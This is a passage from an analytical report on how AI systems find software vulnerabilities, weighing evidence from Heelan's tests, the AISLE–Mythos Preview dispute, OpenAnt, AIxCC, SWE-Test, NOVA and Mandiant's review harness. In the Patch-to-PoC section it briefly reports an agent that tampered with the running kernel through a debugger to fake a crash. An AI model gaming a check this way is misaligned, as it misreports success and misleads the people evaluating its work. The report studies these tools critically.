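The first column also adds up to 102 in the original, perhaps because some runs made more than one report. Using the counts as given, about 22% of the reports on the small excerpt were real.

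The effect on cost is larger than the fall from eight to one suggests. At 8% per run, a searcher needs 28 runs for a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, because

1 - 0.92^28 ≈ 0.90.

At a 1% success rate per run, reaching the same chance of finding the flaw takes 230 runs. The model also reads almost four times as much text in each run, so the total reading grows about thirtyfold. This estimate is shaky because it rests on one success in 100 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5% or well below 0.1%. But it is clear enough that the same flaw became harder to find when Heelan chose the code less carefully.

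The smaller excerpt he had carefully chosen did not include the command for logging off, so no number of runs on it would have found the use-after-free there. He had not known about this flaw and came across it while reading the reports on the larger body of code. It was the zero-day that made his post famous. An expert who narrows the search makes the expected flaw easier to find but may exclude unexpected ones.

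Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise in the larger test at about 1 to 50, and he had no automatic way to tell them apart. He selected excerpts partly because models did worse as he gave them more code. Newer scaffolds, including Anthropic's, largely avoid this problem by letting the model open files as it needs them.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview's bugs

In April 2026, the same issue became central to a public argument about how special Mythos Preview was. Fort, of AISLE, isolated the code behind some of the bugs Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models in single requests without tools. All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, which is tiny by current standards. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model identified the whole chain of errors, another identified part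 of it, and a third classed the code as robust.

Fort argues that the system matters more than the model because the search can be split into separate jobs, such as choosing code, spotting the mistake, checking it and fixing it. He says that cheap models can already do much of the spotting and that a well-designed scaffold will supply them with the right code.

Critics replied that choosing the code is much of the task. In the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one reader contrasted sifting through a million lines with being handed three lines that contain a bug. Fort largely concedes the factual point. He says that his prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider how numbers wrap around when they grow too large, and that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The two sides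 still disagree about whether software can choose the code cheaply.

A reader, Chase Brower, later gave one of the small models the fixed version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the vulnerable code in all 18 runs and the fixed code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes.

These numbers make the original eight out of eight much less impressive. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and the models flag every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. The chance that a flagged function is really flawed is then

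0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 2/3) ≈ 0.0015,

or about 1 in 670, which is hardly better than picking functions at random. This is a harsh test, because a freshly fixed function looks very much like the broken one, and ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms. But a model that reports a flaw either way has not shown that it can tell the difference. Fort takes the result as further evidence that models need a good system around them. It is also evidence that his first experiment had tested very little of what such a system must do.

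Fort's *System Over Model* responds to the complaint about hand-picked code with nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that puts every file in a project through the same steps. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, searches it for flaws, and then rechecks each finding over several rounds. During these rounds it can search the rest of the project for text, but it never runs the code.

Fort first tried the scanner on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, 1,653 lines instead of one function. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and stayed quiet about it in 17 of 18 runs on the fixed file. Three of the models had also taken part in the earlier test, which allows a fairer comparison:

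| Three models in both tests | Isolated function, single request | Whole file, nano-analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code: found the flaw | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fixed code: still reported it | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

On each version, the scanner reported the flaw in three fewer runs, which cut correct detections by a third and false alarms by three-quarters. However, runs that did not report this flaw may still have raised other false alarms about the same file.

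The more realistic test was a scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. It took ten hours, and the API bill for all the experiments was under $100. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and a number of them were real. They included a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity the FreeBSD security team had not yet decided. This is good evidence that cheap models can find unknown flaws without anyone choosing the code for them. The scanner's precision is unknown because nobody checked the remaining findings.

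In an outside rerun described in *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files around the known flaw, using two models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. With one of them, Gemma 4 31B, the scanner accepted 30 findings. clearbluejar checked all 30 against the code and found one real defect, which was not the known flaw. Gemma had missed the known flaw because it hallucinated a length check.

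clearbluejar first concluded that Gemma wasn't good enough, then repeated the scan of that file. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeats. The original miss was bad luck, and similar misses could mislead this whole dispute, which rests largely on tests with three runs per model. The false reports were harder to eliminate. clearbluejar added a step in which the same model traces each finding back to a point where an outsider's input enters, and rejects the finding if there is no such point. This cut the 30 findings to five. When he separately fed in a correct report of the known flaw, the step kept it all five times.

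Changing the system while keeping the same model removed most of the noise, which supports Fort's view. But clearbluejar says someone still has to check the five remaining cases by hand, so the shorter list may contain no real vulnerabilities. He also teaches a course on building such systems, so he has some stake in the conclusion.

Fort's results show that the model matters too. He tested nano-analyzer on three flaws, with three runs per flaw for most models. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all 9 runs, while GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest version, found it in 5 of 9. One of the three flaws was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Fort chose it because nano-analyzer detected it most reliably. AISLE's full system had found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, and nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of them.

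That full system supports AISLE's position much better than the small models do. By April, it had produced more than 180 externally validated CVE records in over 30 projects, using models from several developers. AISLE later claimed that the system, using widely available models, matches Mythos Preview at finding zero-days, though not at writing exploits. AISLE sells the system, but its claim rests on findings that the software's maintainers confirmed, which is a demanding standard.

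Choosing which code to examine is much of the task, as critics say and Heelan's numbers support. But a person doesn't have to do the choosing, at least for memory errors in readable code. A cheap scanner can look at all the code, though somebody then has to pick the real findings out of hundreds, so much of the choosing now happens after the search instead of before it.

### Letting software choose

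People can avoid choosing code by hand by scanning everything or by narrowing the search automatically. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a system that narrows the search with conventional program analysis before any model reads the code. The system lists every function in a project and records which functions call which. It then finds where outside input enters, follows the calls from those points and discards every function they don't reach.

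This cut 64,132 functions to 2,281 across eight open-source projects. OpenAnt packages each remaining function with the functions it calls, to a default depth of three. Heelan used the same depth, but he chose it to suit a flaw he already knew about, while OpenAnt uses it by default for every function it packages.

Models carry out the remaining steps. One sorts the functions by how exposed they are, which left 586, and another looks for flaws, which left 376. A model then plays a remote attacker with only a browser and no special access, and tries to work out an attack against each candidate. This cut the list to 190. Finally, a model builds a test environment for each one and runs the attack, which worked in 144 cases (76%). The whole evaluation cost $1,461, compared with an estimated $23,700 without the first filter.

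Models wrote both the attacks and the environments, so an attack may have succeeded partly because the environment differed from the real application. Korda and Evron, who work for OpenAnt's maker, Knostic, rely on these tests rather than on the judgment of the projects' maintainers. But the attacks at least ran, so the tests are better evidence than a model's opinion of its own findings.

A bigger unknown is how many vulnerabilities were among the 61,851 functions that the first filter discarded, which nobody has checked. Korda and Evron object to measuring recall against lists of known flaws, because many of those flaws are of kinds that OpenAnt is not designed to find. That is a fair objection to a single overall score, but researchers could still take known flaws of the kinds OpenAnt is designed to find and check whether the filter keeps the functions containing them.

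OpenAnt's filter kept 390 of OpenSSL's 15,232 functions, and the tool ended with three candidates and one working demonstration. This result can't be compared directly with AISLE's 15 flaws, because those may already have been fixed in the version OpenAnt examined. OpenAnt recognises entry points partly by the markers that web frameworks attach to functions. A C library like OpenSSL has no such markers, so the filter may work better on the web applications in the sample.

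### Whole projects with planted flaws

The US defence research agency DARPA banned people from helping the systems once its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) had begun, according to Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second in the final that August. Teams earned points for finding vulnerabilities, proving they existed and patching them. The organisers supplied the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, with flaws added deliberately. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the final had 53 challenges in 28 code repositories, and the systems analysed 54 million lines of code.

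The teams found 54 of the seeded flaws and patched 43. DARPA has published two sets of success rates. In its presentation, it counts 70 known vulnerabilities and reports that 77% were found and 61% patched. On its results page, it reports 86% and 68%, which correspond to 54 and 43 out of 63. It describes the 68% there as a share of the vulnerabilities that the teams identified, but 43 out of 54 would be 80%.

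Whichever base is used, this rate is one of the few measurements of recall on code of realistic size. It counts a flaw as found if any finalist's system found it, so a user of one system should expect a lower rate. The rate was 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, but the semifinal used different challenges, drawn from only five repositories.

The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C, one of which DARPA labels a "replay". Finding these was closer to an ordinary search, since the organisers could not have shaped the task around flaws they didn't know about. As is usual with real flaws, there is no recall figure for them.

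Running the competing systems in the final cost about $359,000 in computing and model use, of which only $82,000 went on the language models. Each successful task, such as demonstrating or patching a flaw, cost about $152 on average. DARPA's total excludes the organisers' work in choosing the projects, planting the flaws and preparing the challenges. Much of that work also helped in finding the 18 unplanted flaws, because they were in the same projects, which the organisers had already prepared for automated testing.

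## The same tasks with and without feedback: the SWE-Test experiment

Naptime, a 2024 set of tools from Glazunov and Brand at Google's Project Zero, allowed a model up to 16 steps per attempt.

GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score on the buffer-overflow tasks was early evidence that such tools help, but they helped it much less on the harder memory tasks. After Glazunov and Brand removed the unintended crash, GPT-4 Turbo on one try scored 0.26 with a plain prompt and a sanitizer, and 0.32 in Naptime. Over twenty tries, it reached 0.32 with the plain prompt and 0.55 in Naptime. The plain-prompt score had stopped improving by the tenth try.

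Most later systems have copied this design. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) says the latest ones all combine a model with tools, context and a loop, but notes that the work on these systems doesn't isolate how much each part contributes. Naptime didn't either, because it gave the model room to reason, new tools and feedback all at once. SWE-Test comes much closer to isolating the effect of feedback, because it tests the same models on the same tasks with and without one feedback signal.

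### Sixty branches

A branch is a point where a program goes one way or another depending on its input. In Jamlabel, whether the program adds a greeting depends on the gift box. Shi and colleagues ran a fuzzer on real C and C++ programs and recorded which branches each input took. When an input took a branch that no earlier input had taken, they saved the input, the branch's location and the chain of function calls leading to it. They made 60 tasks this way from 16 programs, including curl, OpenSSL and the PHP language.

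The model receives the program's source code and the location of one branch, and must write an input that makes the program take that branch. The saved input, which the model never sees, proves that an answer exists. The answer depends on a particular build of the program, so the model can't reproduce a published answer from its training data.

| How far the model's input gets | Score |
|---|---|
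| Takes the branch | 2 |
| Reaches the function containing the branch, but goes the other way | 1 |
| Doesn't reach the function | Between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the saved route it follows |

Only a score of 2 counts as a pass. In the feedback mode, the model can submit a trial input, see its score and revise the input. In the other mode, it submits an answer without seeing any score.

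The signal is coarse. It rises as the input follows more of the route, reaches 1 at the right function, and stays there until the input takes the branch. With Jamlabel, a similar signal would show that the program had reached its copying routine, but not whether the title was too short or lacked a greeting.

### What the signal was worth

Shi and colleagues ran seven models in Claude Code in both modes, with one try per task.

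| Model | Passes with feedback, of 60 | Passes without, of 60 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33 (55.0%) | 30 (50.0%) | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25 (41.7%) | 16 (26.7%) | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 (35.0%) | 5 (8.3%) | 16 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 21 (35.0%) | 5 (8.3%) | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 21 (35.0%) | 15 (25.0%) | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 18 (30.0%) | 9 (15.0%) | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 (23.3%) | 1 (1.7%) | 13 |
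| Mean | 36.4% | 19.3% | 17.1 points |

Every model did better with feedback. The partial scores also show where the gain came from. With feedback, the models' inputs reached the right function in 75.2% of tasks, and 48.4% of those inputs went on to take the branch. Without it, the figures were 62.6% and 30.8%. Multiplying them gives the two averages:

0.752 × 0.484 ≈ 0.364 and 0.626 × 0.308 ≈ 0.193.

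Feedback made the models about 1.2 times as likely to reach the function, and about 1.6 times as likely to succeed once there. The second effect is surprising, because the signal gives no further guidance between reaching the function and succeeding. Feedback probably helped at that stage by showing the models that they hadn't succeeded yet, so they kept searching. In the runs that Shi and colleagues could read, models without feedback sometimes submitted a near miss and stopped, while successful models with feedback used the scores to revise their guesses. If so, even a yes-or-no check helps a good deal, and models lose much of the benefit on a target that doesn't offer one.

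Kimi-K3 doesn't fit this account. It reached the right function in 31 tasks with feedback and 42 without, yet passed more tasks with feedback. When a run breaks down, Shi and colleagues count it as failing to reach the function, which may explain some of the difference.

### The trouble with input constraints

Shi and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is inferring what conditions an input must satisfy. With feedback, 163 of the 267 failures (61%) reached the right function but did not take the right branch, compared with 182 of 339 (54%) without feedback. Results varied widely between programs. On SQL-parser tasks, 82% of attempts with feedback never reached the right function, compared with 17% on PHP tasks.

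The evidence suggests that the models could get an input to the right code more often than they could make it do the right thing there. We can't tell from the scores whether inference was the step that failed, because a model could have worked out the condition correctly, built a faulty file, and still scored 1.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in the Linux kernel. The researchers gave an agent the patches for 100 known flaws and asked it to trigger each flaw in the unpatched kernel. The agent often set breakpoints, which pause the program when it reaches a chosen line. The kernel hit at least one breakpoint in all 29 of the stronger model's failed runs that used them. The researchers also examined 13 persistent failures by hand and found that eight came from misunderstanding the flaw's cause.

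### Do stronger models need feedback less?

In the table, models that did better without feedback generally gained less from having it, and Qwen3.8-Max hardly gained at all. If this pattern holds, it is important for transfer, because future models might lose little on targets that give no feedback.

But the gap between 55% and 50% is three tasks, and each task had one try. Pu and colleagues ran their stronger model twice on the same 100 flaws with nothing changed. The totals were close, at 56 and 52, but 18 flaws had different outcomes in the two runs. At that rate, about 11 of SWE-Test's 60 outcomes would change on a rerun. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the total would typically move by about

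√11 ≈ 3.3 tasks.

Chance alone could therefore produce Qwen3.8-Max's whole gain, or hide a gain two or three times as large. This is only a rough guide, because the kernel results come from different tasks and models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 16 extra tasks and GLM-5.1's 13 are too many for chance to explain.

The pattern across models also comes partly from how the gain is calculated. A lucky run without feedback makes a model look stronger and its gain look smaller, even if feedback helps every model equally. Another possible reason is that the strongest model had few unsolved tasks within its reach. Even with feedback, the seven models passed only 6% of their attempts on the SQL parser and 7% on HarfBuzz, a text-layout library.

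Qwen3.8-Max may even have produced its own feedback by compiling the program and trying inputs on its own copy. Shi and colleagues describe the mode without feedback as a test of reasoning from the source alone, but every run had a processor, network access and up to 24 hours, and they don't explain what stopped a model from doing this. If it did, its 50% would be evidence for the rebuilding hypothesis rather than the reasoning one.

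A smaller experiment in SWE-Test varies how much one model reasons, which avoids comparing different models:

| GLM-5.1's reasoning effort | Passes with feedback | Passes without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Medium | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| High | 23 | 11 | 12 |

With high reasoning effort, GLM-5.1 passed more than twice as many tasks without feedback, but feedback still added about as many passes as before. Feedback had multiplied the number of passes by nearly four, and at high effort it multiplied them by about two. GLM-5.1 therefore needed feedback less at high effort if the benefit is measured as a ratio, but not if it is measured in tasks added.

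Galea Curmi and Wilde provide better evidence that stronger models need less help. They tested four models on the code of one real product, comparing a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions connect. They counted the findings, giving more weight to severe ones, and averaged two runs. The detailed prompt raised this weighted count by 86% for the small Gemma-4-31B, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5.

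That decline looks clean, but it concerns context, not feedback, and the two could easily affect a strong model differently. A strong model can work out which functions call which by reading the code, so a map of those calls adds little. The result of running an input is harder to work out by reading.

Settling the question would require repeating each SWE-Test task several times with more models near the top of the range. Shi and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they have no figures for Mythos Preview or the other models behind many of the best-known results.

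### Changing the scaffold

Claude Code turned out to matter as much as the feedback. Shi and colleagues also ran five of the seven models in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. GLM-5.2's pass rate with feedback fell from 41.7% to 10.0%. Averaging the five models that ran in both scaffolds gives a fairer comparison than the headline means:

| Mean of the same five models | With feedback | Without feedback |
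|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Terminus 2 | 7.2% | 3.2% |

Feedback raised the score by 21 points in Claude Code but only four in Terminus 2. It helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it, and checking the score more often is not enough. Kimi-K2.6 typically checked its score about 25 times per task in Terminus 2 and passed 3.7% of tasks. In Kimi Code, its developer's own scaffold, it typically checked only four times per task but passed 16.7%. It did best in Anthropic's Claude Code, at 35.0%.

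This supports the tooling hypothesis, but part of the gap may reflect how well each scaffold fitted the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A low score in Terminus 2 could have a similar cause.

In other studies, the scaffold's effect varies widely. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) covers three models in three scaffolds and attributes only 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model. In that study, the scaffold mostly affected how many tokens (units of text) the models used. One model used twice as many per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

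Even the instructions inside a scaffold can matter. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), Snyk, which sells security scanners, replaced a scaffold's built-in instructions for security reviews. The number of known vulnerabilities found in 19 applications rose from 83 to 93 out of 105, and the cost fell by 37%, though this was a single run. Results also varied by model. With the same scaffold and prompt, Claude Opus 5 found 14 vulnerabilities that Sonnet 5 missed, but missed two that Sonnet 5 found.

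### From reaching a branch to finding a bug

A model can take a branch without finding a vulnerability, because the code it leads to is usually harmless. In these 60 tasks, the researchers had also already chosen which branch to reach. Reaching the vulnerable code is the lowest level of achievement in ExploitBench, as Epoch AI describe it, below causing a crash. SWE-Test's fixed tasks measure a skill needed for that lowest level. A fuzzer had also reached all 60 branches, so none was beyond the older method.

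SWE-Test's third mode, Online Arena, is closer to a real search because the models must choose which parts of the code to target. Shi and colleagues first ran a fuzzer for 72 hours on each of 11 programs to exhaust the easy discoveries. Five models then spent 12 hours on each program, trying to extend the coverage (the share of the code that the inputs exercise) and find bugs. They had a tool that listed the branches no input had yet reached.

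The score is the share of the remaining code that a model manages to cover. If the fuzzer's inputs cover 60% of a program and the model raises this to 70%, the model scores

(70 - 60) / (100 - 60) = 0.25.

The actual score averages this figure over four measures of coverage. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview led with 0.31, and Qwen3.7-Max came last with 0.25.

The models found 13 distinct bugs in six programs, which Shi and colleagues confirmed by hand. Some models found the same bugs, so there were 18 detections in all, nine of them in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven bugs and Qwen3.7-Max found none. These are real discoveries in code that a fuzzer had just searched for three days, so they are better evidence of vulnerability finding than branch counts. But the models were also looking for hangs, memory leaks and incorrect behaviour, and Shi and colleagues don't say how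 many of the 13 bugs were vulnerabilities.

Within a single program, coverage did not reliably predict how many bugs a model found. On SQLite, three models had coverage scores between 0.69 and 0.71, but one found two bugs and the other two found none. *Test vs Mutant* (2026), a study of automatic software testing outside security, reports a similar result. With coverage as the only feedback, its system wrote tests that caught 34% of faults, while another version with slightly lower coverage caught 40%.

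Online Arena has no version without the coverage tool, so it can't show how much the tool contributed to the 13 bugs.

### Taking away other tools

Other experiments from 2026 removed a particular tool and kept the rest. Their results look contradictory at first.

In *FuzzingBrain V2*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final. After a few failed attempts, the system can trace which functions an input ran and where it left the intended route. It found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities with these tracing tools and 28 without them. Of the 12 that the researchers classed as hard, it found nine with the tools and one without. It found 27 of the other 28 in both cases.

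One of their examples shows why. A program looks up a timestamp in a list with 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59, and fails if the seconds field is 60. That happens only during a leap second, and an earlier check rejects most such times. The agent kept sending plausible leap seconds that never reached the faulty code. After about 40 rounds, it saw this in the trace and began trying leap seconds from history until one passed the check. The whole search took 127 rounds. Without the trace, the agent could not easily have known whether it was wrong about the flaw or its inputs were not reaching the faulty code.

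When Pu and colleagues removed the debugger from their kernel agent, the stronger model's successes went from 56 to 55 out of 100, and the weaker model's stayed at 47. Removing the programmers' notes that accompanied the patches lowered successes much more, from 56 to 39 for the stronger model and from 47 to 36 for the weaker one. So help given before the task mattered more here than a tool for watching the program run.

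The debugger probably mattered little because the agent could still run the kernel, read its messages and see crashes reported by a sanitizer. Pu and colleagues found that the agent mostly used the debugger to confirm hypotheses it had already formed. In four cases it used the debugger to tamper with the running kernel and fake a crash, which the researchers counted as a failure. Losing a tool seems to hurt performance when nothing else provides the same information, as with the trace in the leap-second case.

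Agents can also work around the loss of a tool. Pu and colleagues removed the command-line programs the agent had used to set up parts of the kernel. The stronger model's successes fell from 56 to 46 and the weaker model's rose from 47 to 50, but neither change was statistically significant by their test. In one case, the agent had made a mistake in its own code and used one of these programs to get around it. Without the program, it read the kernel's source, found the mistake and triggered the flaw directly.

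*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its agent, which receives coverage reports after each failed attempt, triggered 130 of 203 known flaws, compared with 56 for an agent using GPT-5. In one case, a report showed that an input had exercised only 10% of a function, and the agent correctly inferred that the program had rejected the file early. But the agent also received the flaw's exact location and an analysis of the code, and it used a different model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the coverage reports helped.

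An oracle is harder to replace than a debugger. *ToFu* reports a trial that removed the sanitizers a language model had matched to each tool and left only the eleven that are always on. Three kinds of flaw almost disappeared from the system's results, including command injection, in which an attacker makes a program run commands they choose. The fuzzer could still send the same inputs, but it could not detect when one triggered these flaws.

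In SWE-Test, and in the tests by Sheng, Pu and Desai and their colleagues, the agents always had the source code. In principle, an agent that read the code carefully enough could have worked out everything SWE-Test's signal revealed, and Qwen3.8-Max may have done so in half of the tasks. Someone probing a website whose code is hidden can't do this, so missing feedback may lower performance there by more than the average of 17 points, unless the website's flaws can be triggered with much simpler inputs than these branches needed.

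## Flaws that cause no crash: the NOVA and Mandiant systems

The models in SWE-Test could determine whether an input had worked from the branch the program took. A missing permission check gives no comparable signal, because the program carries out a request it should have refused and returns a normal page.

In August 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, each described a system that searches source code for such flaws on a large scale. The Palo Alto Networks system is called NOVA. Both systems could read all the code they searched, so the main thing they lacked was an oracle.

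### What an oracle would have to know

Suppose Jamlabel's makers open a web shop. Each order has its own page, whose web address ends in the order number. The site checks that visitors have logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the order is theirs. Ana opens her order, number 1041, changes the number in the web address to 1042, and sees Ben's name, address and gift message.

A sanitizer would report nothing, since the site used its memory correctly. The server's log would show one more successful request. Oddly, a correct version of the shop is the one that would return an error. The page itself doesn't give the flaw away either, because some people are supposed to see it:

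| Who opens order 1042 | What the site returns | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who placed the order | The order page | Yes |
| Cara, who will receive the gift | The order page | Yes |
| A packer in the warehouse | The order page | Yes |
| Ana, another customer | The order page | No |

To tell Ana's request from the others, an oracle needs information about who is asking, how that person is connected to the order, and what the shop allows. The shop's database probably holds the first two, but its owners may never have written down what they allow, and someone reading the code could easily miss that gift recipients are allowed to track their parcels. A sanitizer avoids this problem because it checks the same rule for every program, that the program must stay within its own memory.

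A tester can build a partial oracle with two test accounts. She uses one account to place an order with an unusual phrase in the gift message, then logs in with the other and requests that order. If the response contains the phrase, the test reports a flaw. This test would catch Ana's trick, but it would raise a false alarm if the second account belonged to the gift's recipient and the tester didn't know the rule for recipients. It would also miss a flaw that let Ana cancel Ben's order without reading it. A shop with four kinds of user and 50 actions has 200 combinations, and somebody has to decide which combinations to allow.

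Some flaws that cause no crash are much easier to check. In path traversal, an outsider gets a program to open a file outside the folder it is meant to serve. A tester can plant a secret file outside that folder and see whether the program returns it. For server-side request forgery, the tester can set up another server and see whether the program sends it a request. Neither test requires much knowledge of what the program's owner wants.

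### NOVA's 14,090 findings

Zou (2026), in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, reports that NOVA searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, only 85 of which matched public records. Of the confirmed vulnerabilities, 1,121 (8%) were types that suit fuzzing. These included 557 memory and calculation errors, and the other 564 were flaws that exhaust a program's resources or stop it from responding. The remaining 92% included missing permission checks, path traversal, server-side request forgery and code injection, which lets an attacker run their own code in a program.

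The 8% depends heavily on which projects NOVA searched. Only 39 of them, or 1%, were in C and C++, the languages that most readily allow memory errors. About two-thirds of the flaws on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, largely because Anthropic chose targets written in those languages. So the two figures don't show that NOVA is better at finding logic flaws or that Mythos Preview is better at finding memory errors.

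The findings were also very unevenly spread:

| Language | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2.0 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| Java and related languages | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |

The last four rows cover 82 projects and 57% of the findings. Zou says these rows include many large web platforms and business servers, while the first two are mostly small packages. He says permission flaws dominate in PHP, Java and Python, so NOVA probably reported many of them, but he gives no total. So we can't tell how much of the 92% needed an oracle based on the owner's rules, and how much could have been checked with a planted file or a listening server.

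### How NOVA confirms a finding

NOVA uses several models in different roles. Discovery agents read the code and look for routes from outside input to dangerous operations, such as opening a file or querying a database. Other agents turn the strongest candidates into working demonstrations. The system then replays each one in a clean environment to check whether it triggers the vulnerability, while "adversarial" agents challenge the finding. Gatekeeper agents decide whether to accept the finding, archive it or send the project back for another search. People are involved only in the final review, and Zou doesn't say how many of the 14,090 findings had passed it.

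The replay is a strong check against invented code and accidental successes. For a permission flaw, though, somebody has to decide what counts as triggering the vulnerability, and Zou doesn't explain how NOVA does this. If a model wrongly concluded that only buyers may open Jamlabel's order pages, it could write a demonstration in which Cara opens Ben's order. The demonstration would succeed in every clean environment even though the finding was false, because replaying it doesn't test the model's assumption about who may open the pages.

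Zou's figures on packages also cast doubt on the word "confirmed". NOVA reported 1,280 flaws in packages that other software uses, and 4,141 cases in which an application could reach such a flaw through its own code. It demonstrated 2,776 of these (67%) from the application itself. Zou doesn't say whether the 14,090 findings include the 4,141 cases. If they do, many findings are repeated exposures to the same flaws, and about 1,365 lack a demonstration from the affected application.

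In a trial on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 unique to it. Zou concludes that a search needs several models. If the findings are real, he is right, and the small overlap also suggests that NOVA is still missing many flaws. But false reports would overlap little too, since different models can make different mistakes. False reports could also explain the small overlap with public records.

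### No public confirmation

Outside confirmation would resolve most of this, but Palo Alto Networks had named no affected project when it announced the results. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* notes that the company also gave no CVE identifiers and did not say when it had reported the flaws to maintainers. The DropTimes' *Unit 42 Says AI System Found 14,090 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, written for users of the PHP-based Drupal system, could not say whether NOVA had scanned Drupal.

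The company's report still named no projects in September, and no outside confirmation had appeared in news coverage by late November. The findings may be true anyway, since the company says it is disclosing them through two clearinghouses, Lightwell and Akrites, which may hold unpublished confirmations. Like Anthropic, the company has good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but Anthropic had outside firms judge many of its findings and published the results. Zou gives neither an outside verdict nor the number of candidates that NOVA rejected.

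Zou also has a commercial interest in a high count, because Palo Alto Networks sells "virtual patching", which tries to block attacks on a flaw before its maintainers release a fix. A large supply of unfixed flaws makes that product more attractive. Zou compares NOVA's total with the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix by August 2023. The OSS-Fuzz figure counts vulnerabilities that were fixed as well as found, which is a stricter standard than the one he applies to NOVA.

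NOVA is good evidence that AI systems can produce plausible reports of logic flaws, with demonstrations, across thousands of projects, but it doesn't reliably establish how many of those flaws are real.

### Mandiant's staged review

Mandiant's process involves more people. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, a system that Mandiant consultants had used for ten months.

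The first agents work out what the software does and write a threat model, which describes who might attack the software, what they can reach and what needs protecting. A consultant checks this before the search continues. This step may matter most for permission flaws, because the threat model can supply the rules that an oracle would need. For Jamlabel's shop, a consultant could add the exception for gift recipients at this step, before any agent mistook it for a flaw.

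A small, cheap model then reads every relevant file to find where outside input enters. For each entry point, a separate agent gathers the code that affects it, including permission checks in distant files. Depending on the entry point, one agent determines who can use it, another traces where the input goes, or both do. These agents hardly check their own hypotheses. Mandiant wants many hypotheses at this stage and lets the consultant filter them by setting how confident the agents must be.

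Several validation agents then assess each hypothesis at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. Another agent reads their reasoning and verdicts, then confirms the hypothesis, declares it disproven, or rejects it because it doesn't fit the threat model or isn't a vulnerability. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* says the agents challenge each other's conclusions, but Mandiant's description suggests that the validation agents review each hypothesis separately.

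Some invented numbers show what such a panel can and can't do. Suppose each agent wrongly accepts a false hypothesis 30% of the time, the agents err independently, and the majority decides. Five agents would accept a false hypothesis with probability

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

The figure falls to about 5% with 15 agents. Mandiant's deciding agent weighs the arguments instead of counting votes, so it may do better. But if the threat model omits the rule about gift recipients, every agent may make the same mistake, and adding agents would hardly help. A higher temperature would vary the agents' reasoning but wouldn't give them that rule.

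Mandiant's consultants run the attack for every finding the panel confirms, and discard the finding if the attack fails. This also catches code that looks vulnerable but is protected by something outside it, perhaps the way the site is deployed. Mandiant advises other defenders to check findings by hand too.

### From tens of thousands of findings to 12 CVE records

Mandiant says the system has analysed tens of millions of lines of code and generated tens of thousands of findings. It has led to 12 CVE records, and about a dozen more flaws are being disclosed. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the 12 records amount to 0.06% of the findings, which looks very low.

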